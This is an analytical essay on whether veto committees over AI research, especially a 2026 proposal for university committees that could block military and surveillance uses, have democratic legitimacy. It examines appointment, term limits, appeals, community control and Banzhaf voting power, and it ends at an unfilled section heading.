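# Democratic legitimacy of veto committees over AI research: appointment, term limits and community control

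## The objection that nobody elected the committee

In research governance, a veto committee is a body that can block a research project or the funding, transfer or use of its results. An advisory committee can only make recommendations. The best-known kind of veto committee is the institutional review board (IRB). In the United States, scientists must get an IRB's approval before they run a federally funded study on human subjects. People worried about military and surveillance uses of artificial intelligence have proposed committees with similar powers over AI research, and a few already exist.

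*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical university that licenses out a face-recognition system on condition that nobody uses it for mass surveillance of political opponents or minorities without the university's approval. If a university committee gives or withholds that approval, it holds a veto. By contrast, the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI came from an advisory group whose permission no developer needed. *Ethicisation and Reliance on Ethics Expertise* (Hedlund, 2023) nonetheless treats such guidelines as a case of the democratic problems that reliance on ethics experts can cause.

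*A survey of national ethics and bioethics committees* reports that in many poorer countries, the national committee that reviews research projects has also taken on advising about bioethics in general. A committee's title is therefore a poor guide to its power, which is better judged by what happens after it says no.

The usual objection to veto committees is that nobody elected them. Sahoo and colleagues have a critic ask, "Who appointed these veto committees?" The objection concerns democratic legitimacy, which decision-makers have when the people bound by their decisions can trace that power back to themselves and hold the decision-makers to account.

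### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the objection runs like this:

1. When a veto committee refuses a project, it binds people who never agreed to the refusal: the researchers, their funders, and anyone who stood to gain from the work.
2. A body may bind people in this way only if they authorised it to do so, or if they can control how it uses the power.
3. The people whom the committee binds did not choose its members, and they cannot correct or dismiss them.
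4. So the committee has no legitimate power to refuse.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a reply has to deny one of them. Most of the usual replies deny step 3, the claim that people have neither chosen the committee nor have any control over it. Electing the members, or appointing them openly, would supply authorisation. Fixed terms, term limits and public meetings are meant to provide control, with uneven success. A published record lets people see a bad decision but not change it, and a term limit removes good members as well as bad ones. Placing the committee inside a university or a funding agency authorises it indirectly. Voters elect a legislature, which funds an agency, which names the committee, but each link reduces the voters' influence.

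Control by an affected community, meaning the people who expect to bear the harm of the research or its use, also answers step 3, though for a different set of people. A committee that answers to villagers living under surveillance drones has their authorisation and none from the engineers it stops. (Who counts as affected is a hard problem in its own right.)

A right of appeal also weakens step 1, because a refusal that someone can reverse is not final. A narrow remit weakens it too. Researchers have a separate complaint about academic freedom, which they could make even against a committee elected by the whole country.

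The boldest replies reject step 2, the principle that binding power needs authorisation or control. On one view, good results can justify a committee that nobody chose. Other defenders point out that without the committee some other unelected person would decide, or that the power only to refuse research is too modest to need much authorisation.

### Authorisation, accountability and override

Authorisation is how a member came to hold power, whether by election, appointment, lot or delegation. Accountability is a duty to explain decisions to someone who can correct them or remove the decision-maker. Override is another body's power to reverse the committee's decisions. A committee can have one of these without the others.

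The German Ethics Council shows that a body can be well authorised but much less accountable. A 2007 statute governs this advisory body of 26 members. The president of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, appoints them all, half on parliament's proposal and half on the government's, for four years with one possible reappointment. This authorisation is about as strong as an appointed body can have. Accountability is weaker because, although the council reports to parliament and government every year, the statute contains no procedure for dismissing a member and mentions only resignation as a way of leaving early. This does little harm while the council only advises. If it gained a veto and the statute otherwise stayed the same, nobody elected could undo a refusal or remove the members responsible before their terms ended.

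Fixed terms protect a committee member's independence only where the rules restrict early removal. If the term is renewable, a member who wants another one has a reason to please whoever grants it. A term limit removes that reason in the final term, but it also removes the last sanction anyone had over the member, which was to refuse reappointment.

Electing the committee would be a crude remedy. Saunders (2026), in *How Bioethicists Can Contribute to Democratic Deliberation*, points out that a single vote covers many issues and combines a judgement on the past with a hope for the future. Representatives also answer only to people who can vote, and perhaps only to those who do, which leaves out children, foreigners and future generations. Choosing members by lot avoids campaigning, but people who agree to serve may differ from those who decline, and new members rely on unelected staff and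 expert advisers.

Legitimacy may come from how a committee decides as well as from who decides. Gregg (2022) argues in *Political Bioethics* that decisions on bioethical questions cannot be "correct" but can be "procedurally legitimate". People who will never agree about the moral status of embryos may still agree on a voting rule, and those who lose can accept the outcome partly because they are free to keep arguing and may win next time. Gregg wants expert committees combined with deliberation among citizens and majority rule. For a veto committee, the hardest requirement is the chance to win next time, which exists only if a refused researcher can return with new evidence or a changed plan and get a fresh hearing.

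The committee's remaining source of legitimacy is its results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill defended democracy on these grounds, arguing that democratic lawmaking forces rulers to consider more people's interests and improves both the laws and the citizens. The political scientist Samuel Bagg also defends democracy by its effects, although he thinks critics have so far had the better of the argument about ordinary citizens' competence. A committee could similarly claim that it stops bad projects and lets good ones through. This is hard to verify because nobody observes what a stopped project would have done, whereas people can see when an approved project goes wrong. Members who expect to answer for results therefore have a reason to refuse too often.

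### Dahl's case against guardians

The case for rule by experts goes back to Plato, who argued for Guardians devoted to the general good who know better than ordinary citizens how to achieve it. In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) calls this the major rival to democratic ideas. He takes seriously its best analogy, which is that if people trust physicians and pilots with their lives, they could also trust experts to govern.

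Dahl, an American political scientist, answers that a patient who follows a doctor's advice has not given the doctor power to decide whether the treatment happens at all. He thinks experts should advise rather than rule. A patient also decides only for himself, while a government enforces its decisions on everybody. Governing takes more than scientific knowledge, because choosing the ends of a policy is an ethical judgement and no experiment settles how much of one good to give up for another. People who agree on the ends still dispute the means. Dahl also argues that even guardians who start out wise and honest are likely to abuse their power within a few years or a few generations. The remaining practical questions are who picks the first guardians, whether they choose their own successors, and how anyone can remove the bad ones.

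Nearly all of this applies to a veto committee. A computer scientist has no special authority to decide whether a weapon's targeting system is an acceptable use of computer vision research, because that is an ethical question. Poort and Bovenkerk (2016), in *Changing expectations of experts*, argue that governments and the public do not distinguish this kind of judgement from scientific expertise, and so expect the wrong things of ethics committees.

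Dahl's argument, however, concerns power on a larger scale. He concludes that nobody is so clearly better qualified than others as to deserve "complete and final authority" over the government of a state. He accepts that governments must delegate some decisions to experts, and he admits that reconciling this with political equality is a serious problem, which he leaves aside. A defender of veto committees can therefore agree with Dahl and say that a veto over certain research projects is a subordinate decision. That claim is believable where a legislature has fixed the grounds for refusal and can reverse the result, but much less believable where the members write their own criteria, name their own successors and are accountable to nobody.

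### The dispute over bioethics committees

Government ethics committees in medicine and biology have long faced the same democratic objection. In 2001 the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, formed a National Ethics Council of 25 members from science, medicine, law, religion and other fields. Stafford reported in *German ethics council under fire* that opposition politicians wanted ethics advice to be based in parliament rather than in the chancellor's office.

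Minou Friele took up the council's case in 2003. Critics suspected such bodies of neglecting the people affected, leaving out part of society's range of values, and working out of public sight. Friele asked what a modern democracy needs when it faces complicated technical problems, how to compose, organise and appoint a committee, and what part experts, particularly professional ethicists, and lay members (people who do not work in the field under review) may properly play in it. Friele concluded that bioethics committees need not endanger democratic values and can do much to help realise them, if and only if they help parliament prepare its work as rationally as possible and do not act as a substitute for it.

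Friele's defence covers a committee that informs a decision parliament then takes. It does not cover a committee whose refusal is final, unless parliament has itself laid down what the committee may refuse and on what grounds. German lawyers have treated the issue as a constitutional one. In *Recht, Moral und Ethik*, Vöneky (2010) spends some 700 pages on when an ethics committee needs democratic legitimation and what the constitution demands.

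The 2007 statute that established the German Ethics Council partly addressed the earlier complaints. It has parliament's president appoint the members, bars sitting members of parliament and government from serving, makes deliberations public unless the council chooses a closed session, and lets members publish their dissents.

In *Ethics as a tool of value denial in the EU's governance*, Littoz-Monnet argues that EU officials who want a technology to go ahead and fear public protest call in ethics experts to avoid democratic argument. The experts' general principles, she says, turn a conflict of values into something like a technical problem, and discussing it in committee keeps it away from the public. The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, seats theologians, philosophers and lawyers beside its scientists, so officials can say they have consulted widely. But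 it meets in private and has no representatives of civil society.

Her earlier study of EU funding for research on embryonic stem cells gives the clearest example. Preston recounts in *Bioethical Expertise and Government* that when the debate reached a stalemate, the Commission sought the group's recommendations and used them to keep control of the process. Tallacchini similarly charges in *From commitment to committees* that ethics has become a way to get citizens to accept technology without involving them in the decision.

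Littoz-Monnet's cases, drawn from news articles, reports and interviews, show convincingly how a government can use a committee. They are a weaker guide to how often this happens, because stem cells were already a public fight, and her theory predicts that officials will turn to ethicists in such fights. A veto committee might also be an inconvenient tool for an official who wants a project approved, since it can reject the project, but the official may not need to overrule anybody. The Graduate Institute in Geneva, summarising her 2020 book, describes experts who restrain themselves to suit the needs of a policy debate. Members who depend on that official for reappointment would have a strong reason to do the same.

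Appointment by an elected leader does not rule out capture either, which is control of a committee by the interests it should check or by a faction with other ends. Preston gives the example of President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, whose members were properly authorised but included a conservative newspaper columnist and several young scholars from conservative think tanks.

Brown (2009), in *Three Ways to Politicize Bioethics*, would keep the committees and judge them by whether the people affected can effectively contest government decisions. He has no objection to presidents and agencies choosing the members, provided the public can comment on and challenge their choices. He also warns that a single consensus recommendation tempts politicians to shift responsibility onto the council. A veto would increase that temptation, because an official could truthfully say that someone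 else had made the decision. Littoz-Monnet's own remedy, in another Graduate Institute summary, is real participation by those whom a technology affects most directly, such as patients, consumers and factory workers. Her position is closer to Brown's than it first appears, since both want outsiders to have a say.

### Who decides when there is no committee

Without a veto committee, the decision to accept a military grant or release a model usually falls to a researcher, a university administrator or a company executive, rather than to voters. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said that the world should accept some bad things for the sake of AI's benefits. "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice," Austin (2026) writes in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, which describes a handful of executives and officials settling such matters in private meetings. Polls that Austin cites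 suggest that the public wants something else: 57% of Americans favour immediate federal regulation of AI, 63% favour a pause in AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards can catch up, and 86% would support independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

There is a precedent in atomic energy. In an early essay excerpted on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2016), Dahl wrote that institutionalised secrecy had put major decisions in the hands of a few people, in a country that held regular elections.

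Sahoo and colleagues also present the choice as one between imperfect governance, with some risk of abuse, and no governance at all. That overstates the case. Their own paper describes export controls, under which a company needs a government licence to transfer listed technologies abroad, and voters can replace the government that runs those controls. A legislature can also ban a use outright. It is fairer to compare the committee with the existing mix of laws, contracts and private choices, and with the laws a legislature might pass instead.

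The comparison still removes the objection's unstated assumption that a world without the committee is the democratic one. But it cannot authorise the committee, which would be another unelected decision-maker. The polls do not help much either, because they show support for standards and safeguards but do not cover who should sit on a committee. Austin is equally critical of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building. It is modelled on the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, which works because a federal agency oversees it. The AI body has no such overseer, and Austin judges it no more democratic than the government dysfunction it responds to.

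An opponent of committees can add that researchers who take a contract decide about their own work, while a committee that forbids it decides about someone else's. Dahl's distinction between personal and enforced choices seems to favour the researcher, but less so when the work affects third parties. People tracked by a surveillance system did not agree to the licensing deal behind it, so the researcher and the committee both decide for other people. What matters then is which one those people can more easily challenge. A committee that publishes its reasons and allows appeals would probably be easier to challenge than an executive in a private meeting, but a secretive committee that picks its own successors would not.

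### Refusing and commanding

Defenders can also argue that a veto committee has limited power. It can only block research; it cannot order anyone to do research, spend public money or write policy.

Saunders has recently argued that the unrepresentativeness of bioethicists is less worrying when their role is mainly negative. They can object on behalf of people who have no voice, such as children and future generations, and if they overlook an objection, someone else can still raise it. He adds that many democracies let unelected judges strike down laws to protect rights, so a check on the majority is not undemocratic in itself.

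But Saunders defends giving bioethicists a voice in policy, and he states that they would not hold vetoes. His point about overlooked objections shows why this matters, since others can still raise an objection that a committee missed but cannot simply restart a project that it wrongly stopped. The parallel with judges is also imperfect, because judges apply a constitution that other people wrote, while a committee with open-ended discretion has no such text to follow.

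Refusal also favours some people over others, because it preserves a status quo that benefits them more. If a committee blocks a diagnostic tool because an army might adapt it, the patients it would have helped go without it, and most of them will never know that it was blocked. Wrongful refusals also add up when a project needs several approvals. Suppose a worthwhile project needs approval from three committees, each of which wrongly refuses one such project in ten, independently of the others. The chance that all three approve it is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, so more than a quarter of worthwhile projects are blocked.

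A power to refuse research usually becomes a power to shape it, because a committee can make approval conditional on dropping a partner or changing a dataset. Sahoo and colleagues provide for conditional vetoes, and they also want the communities that hold veto authority to direct institutional resources towards peaceful technologies, which is a power to command. A committee's power also depends on the default rule, meaning what happens to a project when the committee reaches no decision. If researchers must wait for approval, the committee can stop a project by doing nothing, without giving a reason. If the project goes ahead unless the committee objects by a deadline, a committee that delays too long loses its chance to intervene.

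A veto committee needs less democratic authorization than a body that makes policy if it can refuse research only on narrow grounds set by a legislature and its refusals can be appealed quickly. It needs nearly as much if it can refuse for any reason without appeal, because its refusals add up to a policy over the years.

### Questions to put to any veto committee

How far the objection holds against a particular body depends on how that body works:

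- Who appoints the members, and to whom do the appointers answer?
- How long do members serve, can they serve again, and can anyone remove them early?
- Who can overrule a refusal, and what happens to a project when the committee reaches no decision?
- What can the public see of the meetings, the votes and the reasons?
- What has the committee actually stopped?

A committee that has never refused a proposal may be ineffective, or researchers may have changed or dropped their riskiest plans before it had to vote.

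## The 2026 proposal for university veto committees over military uses of AI

Sahoo and colleagues propose answers to most of these questions. They want universities to set up committees that can refuse military funding for AI research and stop the transfer of its results for use in weapons or abusive surveillance. Sahoo is an independent researcher, and the three co-authors, Vinija Jain, Aman Chadha and Divya Chaudhary, work at Meta AI, Amazon Web Services, Stanford and Northeastern University. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, lists the paper in its 2026 programme. The main text is short, and most of the rules are in long appendices that are sometimes inconsistent with each other or with the main text. Nobody has yet tested a committee of this design, so for now the rules are the main thing to judge.

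### The case for a veto

AI researchers produce ethics statements, impact assessments and codes of conduct, but the people who write these documents usually cannot stop a project. Sahoo and colleagues give several reasons why the documents change so little. Researchers, administrators, licensing staff and procurement officials share the responsibility, so each can blame someone else. A university that turns down military money puts itself at a disadvantage to one that accepts it. And an institution that has written down its concerns may feel it has done its duty, even if the project goes ahead unchanged.

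In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) cite an estimate that the potential value of AI-related spending by the US Department of Defense rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023, which was 95% of all AI-related federal funding.

For precedents, the paper turns to nuclear inspections, IRBs and export controls. All of them rest on public law. States signed the treaty behind nuclear inspections, federal regulations require IRBs, and governments issue export licences under statute. The nuclear inspectorate is also an odd example of a veto, since it cannot impose sanctions itself and has to refer violations to the UN Security Council. Sahoo and colleagues present it as an advantage that their own committees need no new treaty or governmental authority. That would make the committees quicker to create, but it also deprives them of the authorisation that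 the precedents have. (Elsewhere the paper does call for federal law, to forbid retaliation against people who exercise the veto.)

### What triggers a review

The appendices list four points when a review should begin. At two of them, a university office has ten days to write a memo on the work's foreseeable military uses.

| Decision | What comes first | The committee's part | If the committee does nothing |
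|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a defence grant | Risk memo | Decide within 30 days | The grant goes ahead |
| Licensing a technology | Risk memo | Approve the restrictions on use | No rule given |
| Deploying it | Impact assessment by the user and the licensor | Approve, require changes or refuse within 30 days | No rule given |
| Releasing code or models in a public repository | Machine-readable conditions of use | No decision described | No rule given |

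The rule for grants protects researchers from a committee that blocks projects by never meeting. It also makes it easy for members who favour a grant to let it through without defending their position. They can stay away until the deadline passes, and the committee doesn't have to give reasons because it has made no decision to record.

Inaction by the committee may have the opposite effect on licences. A licence must contain restrictions that the committee has approved, so on a literal reading a committee that does nothing delays the licence indefinitely. A university adopting this design would have to add rules for what happens when the committee does not act, and these could matter more than the voting rules.

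The risk memo comes from the grants administrator or the technology transfer office, which licenses the university's inventions to outside firms. These offices know the contracts well, but they also exist to bring in money, and the paper concedes that broad restrictions could reduce licensing revenue. A committee that relies on their memos may hear too little about the risks. As a partial remedy, the model charter lets any committee member, any faculty member or an outside community representative start a review, though they would still have to learn about the deal in time.

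The committee may not refuse a project for just any reason. Sahoo and colleagues suggest four grounds:

- autonomous weapons without meaningful human control;
- mass surveillance of political opponents or ethnic minorities;
- violations of humanitarian or human rights law;
- systems designed for forced displacement or ethnic cleansing.

Under the proposal, vetoes would also have to be based on credible, documented risks, and legitimate civilian uses would be exempt. This remit is fairly narrow, but the university or the committee would write it, rather than a legislature.

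A sample rule for autonomous systems makes the test more exact. The research must have a direct application to autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and either a defence agency paid for the work, a defence organisation has approached the researcher about using it, or the publication explicitly discusses weapons. The last condition creates a bad incentive, because a researcher with no defence connections can avoid a possible veto by publishing a method without warning readers about its military use.

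The requirement of a direct application would also let through much of what critics of military funding worry about. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia describe a study by Widder and colleagues of US defence grant calls from 2007 to 2023. The study found signs that proposals had a better chance if they matched military objectives, even in programmes for "basic research". Some calls listed training students for the defence workforce among their criteria. Defence money triggers a review, so the committee would see such grants, but it would seldom have grounds to refuse them.

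### Seats, pay and terms

The appendices describe membership twice, once in a model charter for a committee of eight and once in a general scheme for a committee of eight to ten.

| Group | Seats in the charter | Minimum in the general scheme | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty researchers | 3 | 2–3 | The research community elects them |
| Ethicists or policy experts | 2 | 1–2 | Ethics and policy faculty appoint them |
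| Affected-community representatives | 2 | 2–3 | Affected communities appoint them |
| Legal experts | 1 | 1 | The law faculty appoints them |
| Other outside experts | none | 1–2, optional | Professional organisations appoint them |

Each member has one vote, and a veto needs five of the eight votes. If a university used the charter with these selection methods, researchers and faculties would choose six of the eight members.

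The proposed university committee has a veto but no seats for elected officials or their appointees. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025), an earlier framework by the same lead author, included "democratic representatives" among seven kinds of participant in AI governance, to supply electoral legitimacy. It proposed only consultation for low-risk systems, citizen panels for medium-risk ones, and binding decisions with veto rights only for high-risk applications.

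The provisions for community members are unusually practical. The university would pay them $50 to $100 an hour, or $5,000 to $10,000 a year, cover their travel, and provide training, interpreters, remote participation and independent legal counsel. Without such help, only people with spare time and money could serve. Community members would still depend on the university for their pay and their lawyer, so it would be safer to fix both in advance so that administrators can't change them later. The proposal also relies on tenure to protect faculty who exercise the veto, but this wouldn't help community members, who have no university job to protect.

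Members serve fixed terms of two or three years and may serve at most two consecutive terms, or four to six years, though they could presumably return after a break. Staggered appointments keep some experienced people on the committee and make a sudden takeover harder. If terms last two years and half the seats change each year, a faction that won every vacancy would gain four seats in its first year, one short of the five it needs for a veto.

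The design includes no procedure for removing a member early. This strengthens the members' independence, but nobody can dismiss a member who takes bribes or stops attending. A veto requires the votes of five of the eight members regardless of attendance, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against the veto.

### Appeals and annual revisiting

A researcher can appeal a veto to a university board that includes outside experts and community representatives. The paper's general principles allow appeals on four grounds: procedural error, disagreement about the facts, a dispute over whether the thresholds apply, and proportionality. Under the sample procedure, however, the board can reverse a veto only for procedural or factual error, so it could not reverse one just because the refusal was excessive.

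Only decisions against a project can be appealed. A community that thinks the committee wrongly let a project through may still be able to start another review when the work reaches a later stage, such as licensing.

The committee also revisits every veto once a year and can revise it if circumstances have changed or the veto is not working. Gregg's account of procedural legitimacy requires that a refused researcher have a chance to win next time, and the annual review provides one. The veto appears to continue until the committee changes it, although Sahoo and colleagues call the provision a sunset, which normally ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. The proposal also doesn't give the voting rule for the annual review, so it is unclear whether five votes are needed to lift a veto, which would let four supporters keep it in place, or to renew it, which would let four opponents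 end it.

### The objection and the six replies

The paper states the democratic objection bluntly: "Veto bodies will be undemocratic, wielding authority over research without legitimate democratic sanction." Sahoo and colleagues accept that this is "a genuine tension" and offer six replies, each a sentence long:

1. Affected communities should lead and control the committees.
2. Research communities can elect the members, or someone can appoint them through a transparent process with documented accountability.
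3. Researchers can appeal, and the committee can revise its decisions.
4. The committee should hold public meetings, take public comments and keep public records.
5. The committee should sit inside democratic institutions, by which the paper means universities and funding agencies, that have their own accountability structures.
6. Members should serve fixed terms with term limits.

The first two replies base the committee's authority on different groups, researchers and affected communities. Researchers would be electing their own overseers and have the most to gain from lenient ones, at the greatest risk to affected communities. Neither reply gives a say to the taxpayers who fund much of the work. A committee could include both groups, as this one does, but then whose authority counts depends on how the votes are divided.

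The proposal handles openness better. The charter requires the committee to publish its decisions in writing, with the risk factors and any conditions, and the paper allows some protection for sensitive information. Deciding how much to protect is difficult for military projects, where the most important facts are likely to be confidential. Public meetings appear only in the reply to the objection, not in the charter.

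### Who has the votes

Readers can check the first reply against the voting rules in the model charter. A veto requires five of the committee's eight votes, so the two community members need three allies to impose one. They need two allies to defeat one, because the other six members can still impose a veto if only one of them sides with the community members.

The Banzhaf index measures this kind of influence more generally. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (2013) defines it by counting how often a voter can change the result by joining or leaving a coalition. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) describes it as still one of the most common measures of voting power and applies it to the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund.

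Suppose each group on the university committee votes as a bloc. The four blocs then have 3, 2, 2 and 1 votes, and there are $2^4 = 16$ possible combinations of blocs in favour of a veto. Seven of these have the five votes required. A bloc is critical to one of these seven combinations if the veto would fail without it.

| Blocs in favour of a veto | Votes | Critical blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty, ethicists | 5 | Faculty, ethicists |
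| Faculty, community | 5 | Faculty, community |
| Faculty, ethicists, community | 7 | Faculty |
| Faculty, ethicists, lawyer | 6 | Faculty, ethicists |
| Faculty, community, lawyer | 6 | Faculty, community |
| Ethicists, community, lawyer | 5 | Ethicists, community, lawyer |
| All four | 8 | None |

The faculty bloc is critical five times, the ethicists three times, the community members three times and the lawyer once, which makes twelve in all. Each bloc's Banzhaf share is its own count divided by twelve:

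$$\text{faculty } \tfrac{5}{12}, \quad \text{ethicists } \tfrac{3}{12}, \quad \text{community } \tfrac{3}{12}, \quad \text{lawyer } \tfrac{1}{12}.$$

Under bloc voting, the community members have a quarter of the power, which matches their share of the seats. Faculty have 37.5% of the seats but about 42% of the power, and the lawyer's share of power falls below the lawyer's share of seats by the same amount.

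A voter's power also depends on the number of votes needed to win, as *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) explains. If the charter required six votes for a veto instead of five, the community's share of power would fall to a fifth. The faculty bloc could then defeat any veto on its own, because the other members have only five votes between them. A university that raised the threshold out of caution might therefore let the researchers under review block any veto of their work.

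The index treats every combination of blocs as equally likely, but real members have allies and opponents, so these figures are not forecasts. If the ethicists always sided with the community members, their joint bloc would have four votes and a Banzhaf share of three fifths, and would need only one more vote to stop a project. Faculty members might also disagree among themselves, in which case the community's influence would depend on persuading people it did not choose.

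### Leadership and control

Sahoo and colleagues want communities to have much more than a quarter of the power. They write that justice "is not merely about inclusion or consultation; it is about control", and they want communities to be able to block projects by objecting to them. They also ask, more modestly, that representatives of surveilled communities have as much decision-making power as technical experts and ethicists. The charter meets this last demand if it means one vote per member, but if it means equal votes for each group, the community members have as many as the ethicists and far fewer than the faculty.

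*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) offers an older way to judge such claims. It ranks, on eight rungs, the ways American cities involved poor residents in federal housing and anti-poverty programmes. On the fifth rung, which Arnstein called placation and still counted as tokenism, officials put a few hand-picked residents on a board where others held the majority. The sixth rung was partnership, in which residents and officials negotiated decisions, and the seventh was delegated power, in which residents had a clear majority of seats or a veto of their own.

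It would be a little unfair to call the charter placation, in Arnstein's sense. Community representatives hold only two of the eight seats, but community organisations choose them, and they have paid time and a lawyer. Arnstein thought partnership worked best when residents' leaders answered to an organised base and had money for pay and for their own technical staff. But in Philadelphia, her example of partnership, the residents' organisation held five of eleven seats, and no plan could go to the city council until the two sides had settled their differences. In New Haven, an example of delegated power, a neighbourhood corporation held eleven of twenty-one seats.

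The seat numbers in the general scheme are minimums, so a university could seat more community members and still follow it. With four of eight seats, community members could defeat any veto, and with five they could impose one. A university could also keep the charter's eight seats but let the two community members veto a project whenever they agree. On the same bloc count, their Banzhaf share would rise from a quarter to three fifths, and the lawyer's would fall to zero.

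Such a rule would deliver what the paper asks for, but it would make the choice of the two representatives critical. Affected people may live in several countries and disagree about the research. Some may want a surveillance system for protection against an armed group, while others may fear that it will target them. Sahoo and colleagues leave the appointments to "affected community organizations" without saying who decides which organisations qualify. If the university decides, it can choose organisations sympathetic to it.

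Sahoo and Chhawacharia admitted in their earlier framework that they had no clear method for identifying and legitimising community representatives, and that this cast doubt on the legitimacy of the stakeholders themselves. The 2026 paper cites their framework but does not solve the problem. In most of Arnstein's cities, too, the residents' groups that officials dealt with did not truly represent their neighbourhoods, and the people who took part were more often upwardly mobile workers than the unemployed or the very poor. A community with its own government, such as the Navajo Nation, has a ready answer to the question of who may speak for it, which people scattered across a war zone usually lack.

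### Protection from the university

The fifth reply bases the committee's legitimacy on the university's. But the appendix on implementation says that faculty governance rules should protect the committee's decisions "from administrative override". If the university's leaders cannot reverse a refusal, their accountability to trustees, legislators or the public does little to make that refusal accountable.

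The protection is well justified, because a president who could overrule the committee would probably do so when a large defence contract was at stake, and the committee would become advisory in practice. Sahoo and colleagues' account of American universities supports this worry. They attribute past failures partly to dependence on research revenue and to defence contractors' participation in university governance. But this account also weakens the claim that universities are democratic institutions from which a committee can draw legitimacy, and they concede that a veto will not "democratize university governance".

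One way to reconcile the two demands is to separate writing the rules from deciding cases. An elected faculty senate, or a governing board with public members, could write the grounds for refusal and amend them for future projects, but no administrator could reverse a particular decision. The committee would then be accountable for its general policy without having to please anyone over a single contract. The paper does not draw this distinction, though its references to charters and faculty governance are compatible with it. A board could still rewrite the rules just before a project it favoured came up, unless changes took effect only after a delay.

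The appeals board could also provide accountability, but the paper does not specify who would appoint it. If the president does, the administration may regain the power to override the committee through appeals. The appeals process is also less independent than it appears if the groups that chose the committee choose the board.

Sahoo and colleagues include a sample federal regulation under which a university that ignores its committee loses eligibility for future funding awards until it complies. This would give the committee's decisions real force, and a federal agency is more closely tied to elected government than a faculty senate is. But the agency would be enforcing decisions it did not make and, under the sample text, could not review. A refusal by five people on a campus could then put a university's federal grants at risk, and that power calls for more authorisation than an internal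 committee normally has.

### Whether the veto covers publication

The main text limits the proposed powers to "transfer and deployment (not inquiry or publication)". Sahoo and colleagues rely partly on this limit to answer the objection that vetoes would slow innovation. They argue that researchers could still investigate and publish whatever they like, and that a review would add only 30 to 60 days to projects that last for years.

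Several other passages go further. One suggests that institutions could delay publication until someone has assessed the risks. The section on grant conditions, including its sample rule for the US National Science Foundation, requires review before publication. A case study of facial recognition lists a "publication veto point", at which a committee could have reviewed individual papers before they appeared. Another says that universities could have restricted the publication of research funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

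The gap is partly a matter of wording. A review before publication need not end in a ban, and the case studies describe missed opportunities, which are not quite rules for a committee. But a committee that can delay a paper has power over publication while the delay lasts, and in AI research a few months can decide who gets the credit. The promise not to restrict inquiry is also weaker than it sounds, because refusing a grant can stop a project before it starts. Public repositories are also hard to separate from publication, since many AI researchers release their code and models along with the paper.

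Sahoo and colleagues defend the narrow version, but illustrate it with examples that need a committee that can also review papers. This inconsistency probably comes from a real difficulty with the narrow version. According to the paper, academics developed facial recognition in the open over decades and published the main algorithms. A veto over licences would have come too late, because police forces and armies could already read how the systems worked. Sahoo and colleagues also admit that repositories cannot stop people from copying code and passing it on. A committee that leaves publication alone will therefore miss many of the cases that motivate the proposal. One that also reviews papers will catch more of them, but it will limit what scientists may tell the public and so will need a much stronger mandate.

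### The toy model

The paper also contains a small mathematical model, which Sahoo and colleagues label a toy. It is meant to show why ethics review fails without a veto. Its first part describes a chain of $n$ actors who share responsibility for a project. The fraction of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

$$\rho(n) = \frac{\alpha^{n-1}}{n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance that each additional actor coordinates with the others. With the default values, $\alpha = 0.95$ and $n = 6$, the result is about 0.13. For a committee with a veto, the model simply sets $\rho = 1$.

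The second part concerns competition. An institution chooses a level of restraint $r$ between 0 and 1 while its competitors average $\bar{r}$, and its payoff is

$$U = \beta(1-r)\bar{r} + \gamma r - \kappa r^2.$$

Here $\beta$ is the advantage from military work, $\gamma$ the prestige from behaving ethically and $\kappa$ the cost of restraint. Setting the derivative to zero gives the institution's best choice, $r = (\gamma - \beta\bar{r})/2\kappa$. If all institutions choose the same level, then $r = \gamma/(2\kappa + \beta)$. With the default values $\beta = 0.8$, $\gamma = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 0.6$, this is 0.15.

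This equation does not quite match the account in the text, in which careless competitors drive careful ones towards military work. In the model, an institution shows the most restraint, 0.25, when its competitors show none, and it shows none when they show full restraint. The incentive in the model is to exploit competitors' restraint, which is also a real problem but a different one from the problem described in the text.

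The model then multiplies the amount of ethics documentation by $\rho$ and $r$ to find the share of harm prevented. With full documentation and no veto, this is $0.13 \times 0.15$, or about 2%. With a veto, restraint equals whatever level the modeller assumes the committee enforces, so a level of 0.8 prevents 80% of the harm. The large improvement therefore comes from the modeller's assumption. The harm equation also leaves out any harm from wrongly refusing research. The model contains nothing about who sits on the committee, so it cannot help determine whether the committee is legitimate.

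A logical formula at the start of the paper has a similar weakness. Under the formula, militarisation does not follow when a protected veto exists and someone has identified a credible risk. The paper concludes that a veto makes militarisation far less likely, but this holds only if committees usually spot the risk. If they spotted it in 30% of projects, the formula would guarantee only that militarisation happens in at most 70% of them.

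### Evidence and alternatives

Sahoo and colleagues call for studies of real veto decisions and for long-term tracking of research that ends up in weapons. The paper appears to have drawn no published reply so far, so the weaknesses described here have not been publicly defended or corrected.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, who presented their work at an ICLR workshop the same year, share the concern about military AI but instead urge researchers to refuse military money where they can, form unions and coalitions, and use petitions, strikes and whistleblowing. A researcher who turns down a grant needs no democratic mandate, because the refusal binds nobody else. A strike puts pressure on other people, but it gives the strikers no formal right to decide.

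Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia point out that refusal is much riskier for early-career researchers and international students than for tenured professors. The gains can also be temporary. Google's employees pressed the company not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which supplied computer vision for US military drones. Some years later, Google and Amazon both agreed to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government and military, and employees had to start campaigning again.

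## Ethics and biosafety boards appointed by the university they check

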